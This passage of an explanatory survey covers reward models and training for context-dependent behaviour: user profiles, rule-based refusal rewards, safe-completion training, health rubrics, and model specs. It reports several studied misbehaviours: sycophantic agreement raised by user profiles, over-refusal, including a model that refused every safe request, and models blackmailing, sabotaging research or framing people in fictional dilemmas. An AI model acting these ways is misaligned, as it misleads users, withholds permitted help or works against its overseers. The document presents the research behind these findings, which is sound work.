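ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, while the ordinary reward model it was built from scored 83.6. We can't credit the gain to the gate alone, because ArmoRM also learned from more detailed ratings. Leng and colleagues found that ArmoRM rewarded high stated confidence on bad replies almost as readily as on good ones. The gate couldn't correct this because it reads only the prompt, so it applies the same weights to a right answer and a wrong one. Gating also makes a model's internals harder to inspect. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for examining reward models, points out that ArmoRM has no single internal direction that represents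 reward, because the weights change with the prompt.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, put the inferred context into words instead. Their classifier uses the prompt to pick one of five options on each of five dimensions, such as tone or the reader's background knowledge. A language model turns the picks into a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's message, which guides how replies are written and judged. The program adjusts the picks so that each option appears as often as it did in the human data. This keeps repeated rounds of training from drifting towards the most popular options, but it doesn't ensure that warm replies go to the people who need them, even if the overall share of warm replies is right.

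### Context that says what the user would like to hear

The strongest evidence against simply adding more context comes from tests of assistants that are given information about their users. In their third study, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 language models on 3,298 messages, each written to elicit agreement with a particular invented user. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average. It rose in every model, from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

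| Text added before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Profile of the user | +6.97 |
| Profile of the user, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 |
| Profile of the user, then a long conversation with that user | +3.53 |
| Long personal conversation, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Long technical conversation, no profile | −1.45 |

A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the effect came from information about the user, not just the presence of a profile. Personal conversation, however, raised agreement even when it came from a different user. The messages and users were synthetic, so the figures don't measure how often personalised products fail. The study tested assistants, not reward models, but a language model acting as a judge could make the same mistake when given the same profile, and training would then pass it on to the policy.

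Research with real users found larger effects in some models. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of chatbot use from 38 students, then asked five models for advice on conflicts in which Reddit readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Without context, 30% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies didn't suggest that the poster was at fault. Adding a memory profile, a summary of what the chatbot has learned about a user, raised this by 45 percentage points. The increase was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini, while GPT-5.1 didn't change significantly. Providing the raw conversations instead had much smaller effects on the three models that got worse with profiles. Jain and colleagues suspect that the profile's accompanying instructions to personalise replies mattered more than the facts in it.

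A reward model can acquire this fault by learning its labels correctly. Suppose half of the users who make false claims are defensive and choose the agreeing reply 70% of the time, while the other half are open to criticism and choose it 40% of the time. Without profiles, the agreeing reply wins 55% of comparisons, and the best fixed score for agreement is ln(0.55/0.45) = +0.20. Add a profile that identifies the defensive users, and the scores become

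ln(0.7/0.3) = +0.85 for defensive users and ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41 for open ones.

The model now predicts 65% of choices instead of 55%, so every test on held-out labels shows an improvement. It has improved for the open users, but for the defensive users it now rewards agreement with falsehoods four times as strongly as before. The numbers are invented and exaggerate the difference that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found in real votes.

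The profile helps in one case and harms in the other because a context can include two kinds of facts. Some show what the task needs, such as that the reader is a nurse, the recipe must be vegetarian, or the summary is for a child. These facts change which reply serves the user better. Others show what the user would like to hear, such as that they're proud of the business plan or distrust vaccines, and often change only which reply the user would choose.

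Many facts do both. A parent's distrust of vaccines can help a doctor decide which worry to address first, as in the Romanian trial, but it has no bearing on whether the vaccine is safe. Excluding opinions altogether would therefore discard useful information. A developer could instead judge accuracy without the profile and use the profile only to judge the explanation and tone. Isley and colleagues' method of settling the verdict before revising the wording works on the same principle, but these studies didn't test such a split in a reward model.

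Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest filtering the profile, summarising it differently, or leaving it out when a task calls for correction. Jain and colleagues recommend using only the memories that matter to the task. This fits the finding that reward models do better with a few relevant facts than with a full profile. But if a developer trains the filter to treat whatever best predicts the user's choices as relevant, it will keep the user's opinions, because they predict those choices very well.

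### Who supplies the context

The company deploying an assistant knows what the product is for and can say so in a system prompt. Pitis and colleagues imitated this by writing one description for each part of RewardBench, and their fine-tuned model's accuracy rose from 83.8% to 87.1%. Such a description takes little effort to write and users can't manipulate it, but it doesn't account for differences between users of the same product.

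Models have had mixed success at inferring more about an individual. Jain and colleagues asked two models to describe each participant's politics from their conversations. Participants rated GPT-4.1 Mini's description at least somewhat accurate in 71% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 45%, partly because the models sometimes declined to guess. Stored memories can also be wrong, and users may misremember what they said. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of assistants with memory, includes questions about past events that the assistant has no record of, to test whether it claims to remember them.

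Users know their own purposes best, but some have a reason to lie. How far to trust them depends on what a mistake would cost. Take the earlier example of a request that is usually innocent but occasionally dangerous. A full answer was worth 1 with an ordinary user and −5 with someone who meant harm, while a partial answer was worth 0.8 and 0.5. If q is the probability that the user is innocent, the full answer is better on average only when

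q − 5(1 − q) > 0.8q + 0.5(1 − q),

which means when q is above 96.5%. In that example, 60% of raters had ordinary users in mind. If 60% is also the share of innocent users, the evidence has to be about 18 times as likely to come from an innocent user as from a malicious one before it justifies a full answer. Typing "I'm a pharmacist" falls far short, because anyone can type it. For a vegetarian recipe or a simpler explanation, a lie would harm nobody, and the user's word is enough.

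A verified professional account might meet the stricter standard, but the developer would have to collect and keep personal information. Ghate and colleagues argue that any system using such profiles should get users' explicit permission and let them inspect and delete their data. They also warn that someone could use the same techniques to push users towards an ideology. A reward model that accurately follows a description of a user's values will follow a false description just as accurately, whoever wrote it.

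## Written rules and rubrics that say when a trait is wanted

Developers can also give the judge that scores replies written rules that depend on context, so that a caveat or an apology raises a reply's score in one situation and lowers it in another. These rules can correct raters' mistakes as well as reward models' mistakes. In an OpenAI experiment, raters ranked replies to requests about self-harm, and some favoured replies that gave a US suicide hotline number, which wouldn't help users elsewhere. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that fixing such a problem in preference data often means relabelling the data or collecting more. Changing a written rule is much quicker, if someone has noticed the problem and the judge can apply the rule.

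### A refusal score built from yes-or-no questions

Mu and colleagues start from two written policies. One sorts requests about sex, hate, crime and self-harm into categories, and the other assigns each category a type of response. A request for help with a crime should get a hard refusal, which is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A request for methods of self-harm should get a soft refusal, which also declines but acknowledges how the person feels. A request to summarize a news story about a crime should get a full answer. Of the two kinds of refusal, only the soft one requires warmth.

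The team found that language models judge narrow questions more accurately than they apply a long policy. They therefore broke the policies into propositions, such as "the reply contains an apology", "the reply refuses" and "the reply criticises the user's values". A grader model estimates the probability that each proposition is true. If φᵢ(x, y) is one of these estimates and wᵢ is its weight, the total reward is

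R(x, y) = r(x, y) + Σ wᵢφᵢ(x, y),

where r comes from an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness. (Some of the φᵢ combine several propositions into an overall class, such as "ideal".) Each response type has its own ranking rules, so refusing can raise the score on one request and lower it on another. This is the interaction term from the hedging example, except that people have written it down instead of hoping that a reward model will learn it.

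To set the weights, the team had a model write four replies to each prompt, ranging from ideal to unacceptable. For each pair in which the policy ranks reply a above reply b, the quantity to minimise is

max(0, 1 + R(x, b) − R(x, a)),

which is zero once the better reply leads by a full point. Suppose the helpfulness model gives a harmful answer 2.0 and a refusal 0.5. The loss is then 2.5, and the rules have to shift the gap by 2.5 points in the refusal's favour to remove it. There are only about 20 weights for each response type, so a laptop can fit them in minutes. The team needed people to label only 518 replies, which they used to tune the grader's questions.

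The table compares three versions of a model of roughly GPT-4's size. People judged the replies for the first two columns, and the last column comes from the grader's propositions. The team took 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations.

| Training data | Free of disallowed content | Safe requests not refused | Free of disallowed content, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
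| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 69.3% |
| Helpfulness and human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 99.8% |
| Helpfulness and rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.0% |

Rule-based rewards nearly eliminated the extra refusals that came with the human labels, but with some loss of safety. On WildChat, 4.0% of the rule-trained model's replies contained disallowed content, compared with 0.2% for the model trained on human labels. Mu and colleagues summarise each model with an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two human-judged percentages, and the rule-trained model has the highest score, 97.1. But F1 gives equal weight to needless refusals and unsafe replies. It also ranks the model with no safety training (95.8) above the one trained on human safety labels (91.7), although few developers would release the former for that reason.

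### How careful labels produced a model that refused everything

The human labels in that comparison had already been repaired. The first model that Mu and colleagues trained on the original labels refused every safe request in their evaluation and got a perfect score for safety. The raters knew the policies well and had detailed guidelines. However, only a third of the safe prompts came with an example of a bad refusal, so the data contained three times as many refusals ranked well as refusals ranked badly.

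If each of those examples were one comparison, the best single weight for refusing would be ln 3 = +1.10, whatever the request. The actual reward model did somewhat better. It scored refusals of safe requests almost as high as helpful answers, so the policy still gained very little reward by answering. Safety examples made up only 1% of the reward model's data. To repair them, the team replaced one of the poorer replies to each safe prompt with a stock refusal, so that the reward model would train on comparisons that refusals lost.

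A rule doesn't need such examples in the data. Whenever the policy refuses a safe request during training, the grader detects the refusal and the reward falls. This works only if the grader is accurate. Across four sizes of grader, average accuracy on the propositions was 44%, 68%, 75% and 94%, where chance is 50%. Safety stayed about the same across graders, while over-refusal fell as the graders got larger. Models trained with a poor grader seem to learn to refuse, but not which requests to refuse.

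Written rules also require a way to choose which ones apply. Mu and colleagues used automatic labels for this, and people agreed with 85% of the labels that called for a full answer, 90% of those for a hard refusal and 96% of those for a soft one. When the label is wrong, a grader will score the reply by the wrong standard even if it applies the rules perfectly.

The mix of prompts still mattered even with written rules. With the default mix, the model's soft refusals were poor in style. They improved when the team raised the number of prompts calling for soft refusals from about a quarter of the number of safe requests to about the same number. Changing the ratio between requests the model should refuse and requests it should answer also traded safety against over-refusal. The policy still has to learn when to behave in each way, and it learns most from the situations it encounters most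 often.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI's next approach tried to avoid sorting requests into ones to answer and ones to refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show how that sorting can fail. They gave o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse unsafe requests, two prompts asking for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. It answered in full when the prompt was worded like an engineering exercise and refused flatly when the prompt began with "Tell me how", though the answer would have been equally useful to an attacker in both cases.

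Safe-completion training judges the reply instead. One reward model scores its safety, s, from 0 for a severe violation of the written policy to 1 for full compliance. Another scores its helpfulness, h, from 0 to 1. A reply can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and offering safe alternatives. The reward is

r = h · s.

Here are some invented scores for a request whose full answer would be dangerous.

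| Reply | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| General explanation without the dangerous details | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Refusal with reasons and alternatives | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Flat refusal | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The general explanation gets the highest reward. If the request were harmless, the full instructions would have a safety score of 1, and their reward of 1.0 would be the highest. The same formula therefore favours partial help for the original request and full help for a harmless one, without a separate category for each.

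The reward also gives a completely unhelpful refusal zero, the same as a severe violation and less than the 0.10 for the mostly unsafe instructions in the table. It discourages dangerous replies only because there is usually something safe and useful to say instead. A borderline reply with h = 0.9 and s = 0.7 would earn 0.63 and narrowly beat the safe explanation, so the outcome may depend on exactly how the safety model scores minor violations.

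OpenAI changed its written policy along with the reward. The old policy on wrongdoing prohibited advice or instructions, while the new one prohibits replies that would materially lower the barrier to harm. A model may now describe well-known car theft methods in general terms. If a user states a harmful intent, such as a plan to blow up a building, the model should still politely refuse, even if the information requested would otherwise be allowed.

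Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. In a controlled comparison between two models that differed only in safety training, the safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, where the user's purpose is unclear, and about as safe on benign and malicious ones. It did slightly worse on malicious prompts about illegal activity, though the researchers think the extra failures were probably less severe. Its safe replies to malicious prompts were more than one point more helpful, on a four-point scale, than the other model's safe replies. GPT-5, which had safe-completion training, was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, but the two models differ in many other ways.

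Part of the gain in helpfulness comes from the scale rewarding the same things as the training. It gives a flat refusal the lowest mark, general safety advice the next and concrete alternatives the one above that. Human reviewers, using their own judgement, reached a similar conclusion. In the controlled comparison, on prompts about illegal activity, they found the safe-completion reply more helpful 53% of the time and the other reply more helpful 30% of the time. They rated 90% of the safe-completion replies and 87% of the others safe.

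When the models did fail, the failures were less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies had a moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

This approach deals with hidden intent by making the reply depend less on it. In the example comparing a full answer, a partial answer and a refusal, the partial answer was best on average but gave an innocent user less than they needed. GPT-5 gives a similar partial answer to the pyrotechnics question. It declines to give the figures, refers the user to professional standards and manufacturers' data, and offers to draft a checklist. A licensed technician still has to look up the figures elsewhere, but the reply makes clear what it leaves out, unlike the partial compliance that people liked in the study by Zheng and colleagues.

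*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of research that favours explanations and safer alternatives over bare refusals. Its own method is more conservative, because it keeps the decision to refuse and changes only the explanation that follows.

### Criteria written for a single conversation

Rules about refusal are relatively easy to state. Mu and colleagues expect subjective tasks, such as judging an essay, to be harder, and health advice has some of the same difficulty. HealthBench, a test OpenAI released in 2025, therefore has separate criteria for each of its 5,000 conversations. Physicians wrote the criteria and gave each criterion positive or negative points. A language model checks which criteria a reply meets.

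One part of the test, on uncertainty, treats hedging differently depending on the conversation. If the evidence leaves the answer open, a good reply should express that uncertainty. If the answer is clear, unnecessary hedging counts against the reply. If the user could resolve the uncertainty by supplying a missing fact, the reply should ask for it. A sentence such as "it's hard to be sure without an examination" could therefore gain points in one conversation and lose them in another.

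Criteria that a physician writes for a single conversation are about as precise as a written standard can get, because the physician has read the conversation before deciding what the reply needs. But writing them takes a lot of expert time, and they don't apply to the next patient's question. A developer who wants to train on new conversations must have a language model write the criteria, and that model may misjudge what is needed. For example, Bhattacharjee and colleagues' rubrics rewarded agreement although nobody had asked for that.

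### Principles for cases nobody wrote down

Developers also publish general principles for any conversation, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec. An earlier version, introduced in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, set a warm and empathetic default style and aimed to cover every reason for refusing a request. The October 2026 version drops most of the style rules. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The new version organises its guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

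Caveats come under honesty, which includes the model being truthful about its uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Refusal comes mainly under harm minimisation, which combines firm safety boundaries with attention to foreseeable consequences. On flattery, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear.

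The closest value to warmth is care, which means attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social norms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that OpenAI removed references to kindness and a section on loving humanity under the heading of style, when neither is only stylistic. The objection has some force because a model can follow a rule about sounding warm without considering what the user needs. But "care" may be too general for a model to work out when a frightened person would want comfort before information.

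The new Spec also distinguishes pleasing people from helping them. It criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and one that privately decides what someone really wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may mention that they could regret it, but the user decides. This would be a sensible way to treat the user who planned to post fake reviews of a landlord. According to Mowshowitz, another new section, on past chats and memories, tells the model to adjust to what it knows about a user without overgeneralising or overriding the details of the request. This is aimed at roughly the problem Jain and colleagues found with memory profiles, though an instruction may not be enough to solve it.

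Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude lists many of the same faults. It treats needless caveats and refusals based on unlikely harms as failures, and says Claude should express exactly as much confidence as it has. It also rejects flattery and empty validation, and bases warmth on concern for the user's long-term wellbeing. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI relies on principles and rules of action, while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue.

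Statements like these are close to what Pitis and colleagues call basic judgments, because they are meant to hold in every circumstance. But a principle this general leaves the model to work out what it implies in each case. Worked examples can help, but Mowshowitz's more serious complaint is that in many of the Spec's new examples, several considerations all support the same answer, so the examples don't show the model how to decide when considerations conflict.

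### Teaching the reasons for a rule

Publishing a principle doesn't ensure that a model follows it. Constantin reports that OpenAI acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec and is testing new training methods. Anthropic has published more detailed evidence on one such method. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to stop Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, from blackmailing people, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime in fictional dilemmas.

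They first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. This helped only a little. They then generated new replies with instructions that encouraged the model to discuss its ethics and values, and removed the instructions before training. Finally, they tried a very different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice.

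| Training examples | Misbehaviour in the test dilemmas |
|---|---|
| None of these | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much text | about 1% |
| Advice to users, before the final revision | 19% |
| Advice to users, revised to fit the constitution | about 1% |

Training on the advice dataset matched the best result from training on the dilemmas, with about 1/28 as much text. The model trained on the advice dataset also did better in a broader automated audit, which is stronger evidence that the training changed more than the model's response to one kind of test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained directly on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail but still misbehaved much more often than later models in unfamiliar situations.

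The last two rows are the best evidence that the quality of the reasoning matters. In the final revision, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the reply to fit it better. Omitting that step raised misbehaviour from about 1% to 19%. The revision may have improved the advice as well as the reasons for it, so the experiment can't fully separate the two effects. Kim and Kim's experiments with reasons for refusing also suggest that the quality of the reasoning matters.

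Kutasov and colleagues also tried selecting the training examples with the preference model used in RLHF, but this worked even worse than keeping the examples in which the assistant behaved well. They think the preference model was bad at assessing appropriate behaviour in such dilemmas. Nearly all of Claude's training in good behaviour had consisted of ordinary chat, so the preference model may have had little basis for assessing an assistant that could act on its own.

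Another approach is to teach a model the principles before showing it examples. Researchers at Anthropic propose model spec midtraining, in which a model trains first on synthetic documents that discuss its Model Spec and the reasons behind it, and then on examples of the right behaviour. They argue that examples alone can leave the intended principle unclear. Kutasov and colleagues found some support for this order. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced one model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefits of such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

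None of this tested hedging, flattery or warmth, which may be harder to teach. Blackmail was wrong in every test dilemma, so a model could improve just by becoming more scrupulous everywhere. A model that becomes more cautious everywhere will hedge better on uncertain questions but worse on settled ones. To show that a model had learned the principle, researchers would have to test both kinds of question and include subjects that the training examples left out.

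A later assessment from Anthropic, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), is less optimistic about training in general. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. *Teaching Claude Why* also found that the obvious kind of training had narrow effects, so the two are consistent, but Lindsey's assessment suggests that the success with ethical dilemmas isn't yet typical. Lindsey also warns that newer models do more of their thinking without putting it into words. The reasoning in Kutasov and colleagues' training examples was the explanation given to the user, and a model could learn to give good explanations without basing its decisions on them.

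Some evidence on sycophancy is more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods for ten known problems, including sycophancy. The best methods reduced the problems on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations and in models up to 4.7 times as large. They also outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop them. But the agents were working to improve benchmark scores, so the result for sycophancy depends on how well the benchmarks distinguish it from warranted agreement.
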